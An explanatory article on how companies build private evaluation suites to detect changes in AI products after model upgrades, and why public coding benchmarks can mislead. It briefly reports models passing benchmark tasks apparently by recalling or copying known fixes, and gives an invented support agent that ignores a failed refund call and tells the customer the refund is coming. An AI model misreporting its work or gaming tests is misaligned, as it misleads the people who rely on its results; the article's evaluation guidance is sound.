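# Private evaluation suites for AI products, and how they detect capability changes after model upgrades

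## What a private evaluation suite is, and what a model upgrade changes

A private evaluation suite is a set of test tasks, and a way of grading them, that an organisation keeps unpublished and runs on its own AI product. Most such products use a language model that another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains and hosts. That company decides when to release a new model and when to withdraw an old one. Each time, the product's maker has to work out whether the product will be better or worse on the new model, and the suite exists largely to answer that question.

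OpenAI releases new models often. Its *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to its service for developers, records releases of general-purpose models of the GPT-6 generation on five dates between 3 September and 17 November 2026. Companies also can't stay on an old model indefinitely, because OpenAI retires its models, normally with at least six months' notice for generally available ones. GPT-5 and o3, which many products once relied on, stop accepting requests on 11 December 2026. OpenAI advises affected customers to run representative requests on both the old model and the replacement before moving real traffic.

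Many companies seem poorly placed to follow that advice. Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), an announcement of a training session, claims that most teams shipping AI agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product. Anthropic gives no figure and has new models to sell, so this is the impression of a well-placed but interested party. The same caution applies to the estimate in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a team without a suite faces weeks of testing when a stronger model appears, while a team with one can upgrade in days. One concrete case of fast testing is the video-editing company Descript, which built a suite from real user projects and gets results on quality, cost and speed in under six hours per model change, according to Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026), a summary of a conference talk.

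People in the field call all of this "evals", which causes some confusion. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* separates three uses of the word: public benchmarks that compare models in isolation, standard numerical scores for text, and tests that a developer writes for one application. A private suite is made of the third kind. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) calls these "contextual evals", and OpenAI's own teams have written dozens of them for internal products and workflows. So even for a company that trains its own models and measures them at length, general measurements aren't enough to tell how a model will do in a particular job.

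### The parts of an evaluation

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support agent, which is a language model that can use tools as well as write. The agent can look up an order, check a customer's identity, issue a refund of up to €100 and hand the conversation to a human colleague. The shop keeps a suite of 200 tasks modelled on requests its customers have sent.

A *task* is one test case with a defined input and standard of success. In one of the 200 tasks, a customer writes that a €40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The input is that message plus a test copy of the shop's database, in which the kettle's delivery date is nine days ago. To succeed, the agent must check the customer's identity before issuing the refund, and the database must hold exactly one refund of €40 against the order when the conversation ends.

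A *trial* is one attempt at the task. The agent will probably ask the customer something, so a second language model usually plays the customer. Models can produce different replies to the same input, so testers often run several trials of a task, where an ordinary software test would need only one run. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and tool result.

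The *outcome* is the state of the world, or of the test copy of it, when the trial ends. Suppose that the agent checks the customer's identity and calls the refund tool, which returns an error because the payment service timed out. The agent overlooks the error and writes that the €40 refund is on its way. Anyone who read only that message would count the trial as a success, but it fails because the database contains no refund. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may say it has booked a flight, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

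A *grader* determines whether a trial succeeded or failed. It can be code, a person or a *judge model*, which is a language model that grades another model's output. For the kettle, a few lines of code can check the database for the refund. The identity check isn't recorded there, so a second piece of code has to confirm from the transcript that the agent called the identity tool before issuing the refund. The shop might add a judge model to assess whether the agent explained the refund clearly. Anthropic's example of a refund task combines all of these checks with a limit of ten turns. The empty refund table shows that the trial failed, but an engineer would have to read the transcript to find the overlooked error.

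The *test runner* is the software that runs the tasks, records the transcripts and adds up the grades. Anthropic calls it an "evaluation harness", which is easy to confuse with the harness inside the product. The tasks and their graders make up the *suite*.

### Why the product is the thing under test

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs surrounding software, called the *harness*, to do something like issue a refund. The harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, recognises when its output is a request to use one, carries out the request and returns the result. A refund can fail because the model's output was wrong or because the harness misinterpreted correct output. Customers only use the two together, and Anthropic likewise evaluates the model and harness together when it evaluates an agent.

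Software engineers have long rerun a fixed collection of tests after each change to a program to catch anything the change broke, a practice called regression testing. In a product built on a language model, someone else may own the part that changes. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave an early measurement of this problem by asking the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions.

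One of their tests used 50 easy programming problems. They sent each answer, exactly as the model wrote it, to an online judge that runs the code and checks the results. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which are harmless on a screen but stop the code from running. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%. That gain is nine problems out of 50, so chance may account for part of it. After the same upgrade, a company whose harness removed the marks would have seen an improvement, while one whose harness passed the text straight on would have seen its product's success rate fall sharply.

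In another test, the harness lowered the older model's score. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside a ready-made question-answering agent from LangChain, a widely used software framework, and its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In the example they print, the March version found the right answer but didn't put it in the format LangChain required, so the agent returned an error message. They offer this formatting problem as one explanation for the rise but don't measure how much of the rise it accounts for.

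Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied to an early version of the paper, which many readers had taken as proof that GPT-4 was in decline. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt), and argued that the results showed only a change in behaviour. One of their complaints was that the programming test checked whether the code would run as delivered, not whether it was correct. The later version of the paper includes results with the extra text removed, and the programming results support their argument. But they also conceded that the distinction is little help to someone running a product, because an application that depends on the old behaviour may break even if the model could still do the task with a different prompt.

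A private suite tests a model and its harness together, so its score is a good guide to what customers will get today but a rather poor guide to what the new model could do after some work on the prompts and tools.

### Three kinds of change

The obvious time to run the suite is when switching to a new named model. The switch may take only a one-line code edit, but much else may change with it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, written for a model released in November 2026, lists four changes that can break software built for the previous version, Fable 5.1. Three of them produce error messages, so engineers tend to find them. The fourth occurs when a conversation moves back from Fable 5.2 to Fable 5.1. The service drops the newer model's reasoning, which the older model can't read, and the request succeeds without an error. Companies switching from a different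 Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, face another change that produces no error. Both models have an effort setting, which governs how deeply the model reasons before it answers. If a request doesn't specify it, Opus 5.5 uses medium and Fable 5.2 uses high. The company notices only that cost, speed and results are different. A team that compared the two models without setting effort to the same level would also be measuring the effect of the different effort levels.

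New models also behave in new ways. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification where they would have made an assumption, and it provides prompt wording for companies that want the model to proceed without asking. In the invented shop, such a model might ask the owner of the cracked kettle whether a replacement would do instead of a refund. If the simulated customer has no instructions for that question, the conversation may stall, and the trial ends with no refund in the database. Some customers would welcome the question, so the shop has to decide whether it wants this behaviour, and then change either the prompt or the task.

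A provider can also change the model behind a name, or the systems around it, without changing the name. Some names are meant to move to newer models. OpenAI pointed "chat-latest" at a newer model on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, and recommends its named models for products in regular use. Models with fixed names can change too. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired an image-encoding fault that had weakened both models' understanding of images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The repair improved the models, but it made baselines recorded in those three days out of date. Anthropic promises in its developer documentation that the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay fixed for a given model name. The systems around them, including safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word,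 can change and occasionally make a small difference to behaviour. Providers don't announce every such change, so some companies run their suites on a schedule as well as at upgrades.

Finally, the company can change its own product while the model stays put. Anthropic did this three times in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent, and users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to the product's settings and harness:

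- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to cut long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a fault that, once a session had sat idle for over an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn. It repaired this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, which it withdrew four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

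Each of the three problems reached users for a different reason. Before Anthropic changed the effort level to medium, its evaluations had correctly shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits at that level, but the company misjudged which of the two its users cared about. The idle-session fault arose only in a corner case, and both automated tests and human reviewers missed it. The instruction about length went through weeks of testing without lowering scores on the evaluations Anthropic chose to run, and the 3% drop appeared only when it tried a broader set. That instruction was also released on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse code that week could not tell which change was responsible. Running a suite only before and after that day would not have separated the two effects either.

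### Regression sets and capability sets

A suite contains two kinds of task. A *regression set* holds tasks that the product already handles, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. Any fall suggests that something has broken, which helps the company judge whether it can release a change safely. A *capability set* holds tasks that the product mostly fails, so its pass rate starts low. A rise means that the product can now do something it couldn't do before, which helps the company decide whether a new model is worth its price and the trouble of moving, and whether it can offer customers something new. Anthropic describes building features that work only tolerably today as bets on the models of a few months later, and using capability tasks to find out which bets have succeeded.

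Once the product reliably passes a capability task, the task is of little further use for measuring progress, but it can move to the regression set to check that the product keeps the ability. A whole set of tasks that the product reliably passes has reached *saturation*. Descript keeps separate suites for measuring capability and checking for regressions.

A numerical example shows why to keep the scores separate. Suppose the invented shop's 200 tasks consist of 150 regression tasks and 50 capability tasks, and it runs each task once on the old model and once on a new one, with the harness unchanged.

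| Invented support agent: tasks passed | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression set (150 tasks) | 147 | 141 |
| Capability set (50 tasks) | 9 | 24 |
| Whole suite (200 tasks) | 156 | 165 |

The new model passes nine more tasks in total, and on that number alone the shop would switch. But the product now fails six more of the requests it used to handle, and customers send those requests every day. Some of that may be chance, since each task was run only once. If it isn't, the decision depends on what went wrong, which the shop can check in the transcripts. If the new model stopped to ask about replacements, adding a line to the prompt may be enough to fix the failures, and the shop would also get the fifteen extra capability tasks. If it gave refunds to people who never passed the identity check, the shop would be right to stay on the old model until it had fixed that, whatever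 the total.

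## Why public benchmarks can miss a change that a product shows

Companies usually publish a new model's scores on public benchmarks. The invented shop can read those scores for free, while running its own 200 tasks on every new model costs money and takes staff time. Whether it can skip that work depends on how closely the public scores track the model's performance in its product.

Most of the evidence comes from programming. The best-known programming benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of a real problem and the project's code from before a person fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 88.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. On SWE-bench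 Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, the two models scored 69.2% and 80.0%.

Other benchmarks showed gains of quite different sizes from the same upgrade. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) reports that on APEX-SWE, which includes building and connecting whole systems, Fable 5 made the largest jump between consecutive frontier models that the benchmark's maker had recorded. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports much smaller gains on Senior SWE-Bench, which has a basic score for working solutions and a stricter "tasteful" score that also considers design.

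| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Rise in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | 6.4 | 56% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.0% | 10.8 | 35% |
| APEX-SWE | 45.3% | 65.5% | 20.2 | 37% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | 39.8% | 46.5% | 6.7 | 11% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful | 25.0% | 29.1% | 4.1 | 5% |

Chance accounts for some of the spread, since Mercor puts a margin of about six points on either side of each APEX-SWE score. But the benchmarks also rank differently in the two right-hand columns. SWE-bench Verified has one of the smallest rises in points but by far the largest fall in failures, which are what a product's users notice.

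### Saturation

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, so that even a correct answer fails, and a model fails 10% of the rest. It scores 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A new model that fails half as often on the sound tasks scores 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, which is less than five points higher. Halving those failures again adds only another 2.4 points, and no model can score above 95% by answering correctly.

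In the shop, the first of those upgrades would halve the number of customers who write back to complain. The effect can be larger when a job has many steps. An agent that has to get ten steps right in a row finishes 35% of its jobs if each step fails independently 10% of the time, and 60% if each step fails 5% of the time.

The system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how a single benchmark can hide large differences between models. Four leading models scored between 91.3% and 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, which made them look nearly interchangeable. On the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the same four ranged from 42.3% to 97.6%.

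A benchmark score near its ceiling can also hide a change in cost. Anthropic considers BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web, close to saturation with its own search tools. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 83.7%, but Mythos Preview used 226,000 tokens per task, compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model processes, so a company running a research agent could see its bill fall sharply after an upgrade that raised the benchmark score only slightly.

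*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are approaching the highest level that models seem able to reach on it. It measures saturation with an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the variation that chance would produce on a test of that size.

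That count depends heavily on one assumption. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated chance variation as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of tasks, so 500 tasks count as about 22. If the best model scores 92.5% on a 500-task benchmark and the fifth-best scores 87.5%, the benchmark falls into the "high" category under this assumption, but into the lowest category if all 500 tasks count. When the researchers tested this choice, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

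Because the index uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, it can also be high when the top models are all stuck at a poor score. That is a different problem, and a new kind of model may make the benchmark useful again.

Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be a good sign. If a benchmark is sound and the best models all score near the maximum, they have probably mastered the task. A company that needs only that task done can choose the cheapest of them, but the score is of little use to a company whose work is harder than the benchmark.

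### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. The low end of that range would be fairly good for a benchmark. OpenAI, which created the set in 2024 by having software engineers screen an older one, later found that more were flawed. It had checked the tasks because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

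OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit didn't cover the benchmark's other 362 tasks.

Most of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct work. In 49 of them, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In 26 more, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a code change that had fixed three problems, but the model received a description of only one.

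Tests like these favour a model that was trained on the original fix. Models learn from huge amounts of public text and code, and researchers call a benchmark contaminated when that material includes its questions or answers. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

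To find out how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem description, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the task's ID. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

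Scores kept rising anyway. Fable 5 scored 95.0%, so it passed about 475 of the 500 tasks. If 82 are flawed, it must have passed at least 57 of those, though OpenAI's engineers had thought such tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Models probably passed them partly by remembering or guessing what the hidden tests require, and partly because many of the tasks were easier than the engineers believed.

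Anthropic disputes that memorisation explains its own progress. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6. When Anthropic removed the problems that a detector flagged as possibly memorised, which made up 8–15% of each SWE-bench variant, the new model's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that, according to Anthropic, appear in no training data. Anthropic was defending its own result, and it admits that the detector is imperfect. But if the detector is even roughly right, memorisation doesn't explain most of the 13-point lead.

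The two effects can push a public score in opposite directions. Contamination can raise the score while the product stays the same, because remembering old fixes to public code helps little with a company's private code. Overly strict tests can hold the score down while the product improves, because a model that gets better at devising its own correct fixes gets no credit for them on those tasks.

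OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it soon had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside auditor who reviewed the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, so the exact figure is open to dispute.

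By then Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index of programming agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that it did so because some models had copied the solution from the project's record of past changes. Under the replacement test, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. A company choosing between the two would have seen their order reverse, though neither product had changed.

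### Test questions and real requests

Even a flawless benchmark may test different work from what a product's users ask for. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain, a researcher at the programming tool company Cursor, compares public benchmarks with the company's private suite, CursorBench. Most public benchmarks still focus on fixing bugs, and one includes puzzles such as finding the best move in a chess position. Cursor's users ask for larger pieces of work, in short messages that leave a lot unsaid. Many different answers to such a request would be acceptable, so the makers of a benchmark with fixed tests have to either add detail to the request or reject some good answers.

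A public benchmark for customer support might give the model an order number, a refund policy and a clear demand. A real customer writes "it's broken again", and the agent has to work out that she means the replacement kettle and not the first one. If a new model is much better at working out what customers mean, a benchmark that always supplies the order number won't show the improvement.

Grading also differs, because a benchmark needs a standard that a computer can apply thousands of times. Programming benchmarks therefore mostly check whether code works, while a software project's maintainers, the people who look after it, care about more than that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review AI-written fixes to 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from their own projects, without telling them which fixes came from a model. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would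 Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, and the estimate is adjusted for that strictness.

In METR's results, the number of tasks that passed the automated tests rose from 51 to 60 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but the number that the maintainers would accept barely changed. Many fixes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number passing the tests rose by only three, and the improvement was mostly in code quality, which those tests don't measure. A team that relied on the public score would have expected more from the first upgrade, though the second could reasonably have seemed more useful to a team that cared about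 getting code accepted.

The numbers are small, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. METR also stresses that the agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a fix after review. Better prompts might remove many of the objections. So the results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark built around the maintainers' standard. It has 150 tasks, with descriptions about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. Cognition, which built the benchmark and sells its own programming agent, keeps the tasks unpublished. One task is to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The printed result is identical, but a later change to the function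 would affect only the first line. The maintainer who wrote the task considered that enough to reject the fix. Opus 4.8 had the best score of any model tested, at 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. The second score is low partly because Cognition selected those tasks for their difficulty.

A stricter standard can also reverse a ranking. On Senior SWE-Bench, GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 56.8% to 46.5% on the basic score, but Fable 5 leads by 29.1% to 15.9% on the stricter "tasteful" score. Which model is better depends on whether the customer only needs code that runs or also has to maintain it.

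Benchmarks are also often run under different conditions from those in a product. Anthropic's headline scores for Mythos Preview come from runs at maximum reasoning effort, averaged over five trials, while a product may use a lower setting to save time and money, and its customers get one attempt. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. When Anthropic raised the time limit to four hours and used a corrected version of the tasks, the score was 92.1%. That ten-point gap comes from the changes to the test, and it is larger than many differences between models. Neither set of conditions is very close to those of a shop that wants an answer within twenty seconds, though the first is closer.

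### Well-known tests as targets

Developers know which benchmarks their customers and investors read. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke, a software engineer, argues that developers must make some effort to do well on those benchmarks, if only by training on similar material. He is fairly confident that a big AI company won't release a model until it can show that the model beats its rivals on some tests. If so, a buyer learns rather little from strong scores, since every new model has them. Goedecke's argument is an informed guess about motives, as he has no inside evidence.

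Training on material similar to a benchmark's is legitimate and may well produce real skill. A model that has practised on thousands of bug reports from Python projects will probably be better at fixing such bugs, which will help a product that does this work but may do nothing for one that answers questions about parcels. The skills that developers can most easily train are also the ones that a computer can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

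Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on similar ones. Akhtar and colleagues found benchmarks with private test sets about as saturated as public ones. This is weak evidence, because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Those four also had public scores that developers could compete over. A company that publishes neither its tasks nor its results gives developers much less to optimise for.

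### The case for public scores

Despite their many faults, public benchmarks mostly agree with each other. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

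Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, a method that looks for the few weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation between models. A single sum captured about half of it. All the benchmarks that Epoch AI lists as main contributors have positive weights of broadly similar size, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. They include SimpleBench (0.27) and the main FrontierMath set (0.25), which keep most of their questions unpublished, and GPQA Diamond (0.30), whose questions are public. The similarity of these weights suggests that public scores are not mainly a product of leaked answers. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found a strong common factor in preliminary results from 39 models and 14 benchmarks.

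This is a serious argument for trusting public scores, and it would apply to private suites too. If one general ability drives results on graduate-level science, programming and trick questions, it probably has some effect on how a model handles refund requests as well.

How much a product gains from a model upgrade depends on why benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. A single underlying ability may drive all the scores, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all and the companies can afford the work. The shop's agent would improve along with the benchmarks in the first case, but in the second it would improve only if developers had worked on the abilities it needs. Benchmark scores look about the same either way. Epoch AI found a small hint of the second possibility in another pattern in its data,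 in which models do relatively well on tasks for agents and relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. It named the pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most strongly, which fits what Anthropic was known to be working on. The pattern is only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI doesn't rely on it heavily.

Earlier findings also conflict. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three separate factors and another that found only one, and attributes the difference to the choice of tests and models.

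For upgrades, a larger problem is the wide range of models in these comparisons. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5. At Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73, two benchmarks would agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better only about three times in four, if scores roughly follow a bell curve. Agreement is likely to be worse for the models a company compares when considering an upgrade, which are usually released only a few months apart.

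### When a public score is enough

Public scores work well for drawing up a shortlist. A model that trails badly on nearly every benchmark is unlikely to be the best choice for the shop, so the shop can leave it out without testing it. Public scores are also a fair guide when the gap between models is very large. A company whose product still uses a two-year-old model can safely assume that current models are more capable. For comparisons over such long periods, a combined measure like Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is better than any single benchmark because it stays useful after individual tests have saturated.

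A single benchmark may be enough when it closely resembles the product's work. A service that solves clearly stated mathematics problems could rely on a recent competition if its problems appeared after the model's training ended and the best models still score well below the maximum. When the stakes are low, a careful evaluation might cost more than the mistakes it would prevent. This could be true of an internal tool that drafts meeting notes, if the staff read every draft and can switch back to the old model the same afternoon.

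Public benchmarks don't cover the risk that an upgrade breaks something, as happened in Chen and colleagues' test when GPT-4 began to wrap its code in formatting marks. The shop's agent depends on its own prompt, refund tool and identity check, and no public benchmark includes any of them.

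## Choosing the tasks

Most teams with a working product already have material for a suite. They try the same few requests before every release, and their bug tracker and support inbox record past failures. Anthropic recommends turning the manual checks into tasks first, then the failures users have reported, starting with those that hurt users most. In the invented shop, the manual checks might be a simple refund and a customer who demands to speak to a human. The reported failures include the cracked kettle and the time the agent refunded the wrong one of two orders.

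### Failures that nobody reports

A suite built only from complaints would be skewed. Anthropic notes that few users give feedback, and that those who do mostly report severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. Customers also have no reason to report failures that benefit them, such as a refund given without an identity check or for a kettle they broke themselves. The shop therefore also has to read some conversations that nobody complained about, and should pick them at random.

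Suppose the shop handles 10,000 conversations a month and 300 of them lead to a complaint. An employee reads 300 of the other 9,700 and finds that the agent made a mistake in 12, or 4%. That suggests about 390 unreported failures a month, more than the number of complaints. The sample is small, so the true figure could be from about 220 to 670, but even 220 is too many to ignore.

Dropbox combined several sources of tasks for Dash, its assistant for finding and summarising a company's files. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how the team anonymised logs of its own employees' use and ranked the most common queries. The team also had language models write questions about widely shared documents, to cover things like tables and images. In low-scoring answers from live traffic, it found failures that those questions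 had often missed, such as poor retrieval from rare file formats, and it turned some of them into regression tests. Automatic scores on live traffic contain errors, but the team only needed them to pick out conversations worth reading.

A large company can automate much of this. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that narrows tens of thousands of code changes made with an AI assistant to 132 tasks. The system removes requests that mention the finished change by its number, because an agent could look up the answer. It also removes requests that no test can check, such as those asking for an explanation of some code.

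Each filter is sensible, but the 132 remaining tasks don't represent everything that developers ask for. The model that judged whether requests were testable also made mistakes. In a check of 100 requests, it rejected 10 of the 57 usable ones and accepted 3 of the 43 unusable ones. And because every task began as a change that a developer accepted, the set leaves out requests where the assistant did so badly that the developer gave up. The shop would make the same mistake if it built its refund tasks only from refunds that went through.

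### Writing a task that can be graded

Anthropic's rule is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and a customer asks for a refund on day 31 because the courier left her parcel with a neighbour for two days. One support manager would grant it and another would refuse. The shop can't grade that task until it settles the policy, and the agent has presumably been making up its own answers in such cases. Writing the tasks often reveals gaps like this, which is a good reason to involve the people who know the policy as well as the engineers.

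Agreement on which tests are relevant is hard to reach. To check their system, two of the Meta researchers independently judged 50 pairs, each made up of a test and a code change, for whether the test was relevant to the change. Both had at least five years' experience and used four written criteria, yet they agreed on only 70% of the pairs before discussing them.

The rule requires only the standard of success to be precise, so requests can be as untidy as the ones real customers send. The customer's message can stay as "it's broken again", as long as the task specifies that the agent must open a claim on the replacement kettle and not on the first one. A task is unfair if it has a requirement that the agent has no way of discovering, like the unstated function name in SWE-bench Verified.

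Requests that develop over a conversation are harder to turn into test tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes tasks from records of programming sessions. In 87.6% of the tasks, the developer had added, clarified or changed a requirement after the first message, so an agent that saw only that message would have had to guess. The system therefore has a model write a new, self-contained description of every requirement still in force at the end, with a pointer to where each one arose in the conversation. Meta instead kept developers' exact words and used only sessions in which the developer had sent a single message.

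Giving the model a complete description is fair, but it can't show whether a new model is better at working out what people mean. Using only single-message requests keeps the original wording but leaves out longer conversations. For a support agent, a simulated customer who knows the missing facts and reveals them when asked is probably closest to the real situation, though the customer's behaviour also varies between trials.

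Each task also needs a reference solution, a known correct result that passes all the graders. For the kettle, a staff member can check the customer's identity and issue the €40 refund by hand in the test copy of the database. If the graders fail that result, the graders are faulty. Without a reference solution, a broken task looks just like a very hard one. In Anthropic's experience, a task that a leading model fails in every one of many trials is usually broken.

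A reference solution shows only that one correct answer passes. The graders might still accept wrong answers or reject other correct ones. To find wrong answers that pass, Lu, Zeng and colleagues break one requirement at a time in a working solution and check that the tests reject the result. They also have a model that hasn't seen the reference solution attempt the task, and look for correct work that the tests reject. These checks made the tests 7 to 9 percentage points more accurate, on a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad solutions.

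The shop can do a simple version in an afternoon. It tries a refund of €4, two refunds of €40, and the right refund without an identity check, and all three should fail. Doing nothing should fail too. Meta's researchers found that an early version of their system had accepted tests that passed even when the agent changed no code, because the tests had originally failed for reasons such as a server running out of memory.

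### Requests where the agent should hold back

Anthropic learned the importance of balancing tasks when it built tests for web search in its Claude app. If every question needs a search, a model that searches every time scores best. So the team included questions where the model should search, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

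An unbalanced suite could cost the shop money. Suppose it has 40 refund tasks, and the customer is entitled to a refund in all of them. The old model grants it in 36 and the new one in all 40, so the new model looks better. The shop then adds 20 tasks in which the customer isn't entitled to a refund. The old model refuses the refund in 18 of these and the new one in only 9. The old model now leads by 54 to 49 over all 60 tasks, and the shop can see that the new model grants more refunds whether or not the customer is entitled to one.

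For tasks of this second kind, the standard should require both that no refund took place and that the agent gave the customer the correct reason. If it checked only for the refund, an agent that crashed on the first message would pass.

Other companies also test for restraint. Dropbox includes questions whose answers aren't in the user's files. Cursor has a separate set of questions that its agent should answer without editing any code.

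### How many tasks, and how hard

Anthropic finds that teams put off building a suite because they think they need hundreds of tasks, and says that 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures are enough to start. This is good advice for a new product, where a single change often has a large effect. If the shop's first prompt left out the refund tool, adding it might raise the number of tasks passed from 12 to 24 out of 30, which is too large a gain to put down to luck.

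The advice stops working once the product is good. An upgrade that raises the success rate from 90% to 93% is worth having, since it removes almost a third of the failures, but on 30 tasks it adds less than one pass on average. Anthropic says that mature products may need larger and harder suites. The number of tasks required depends on how small a change the team wants to detect and how much results vary by chance, but for many upgrades of an established product it will be well above 50.

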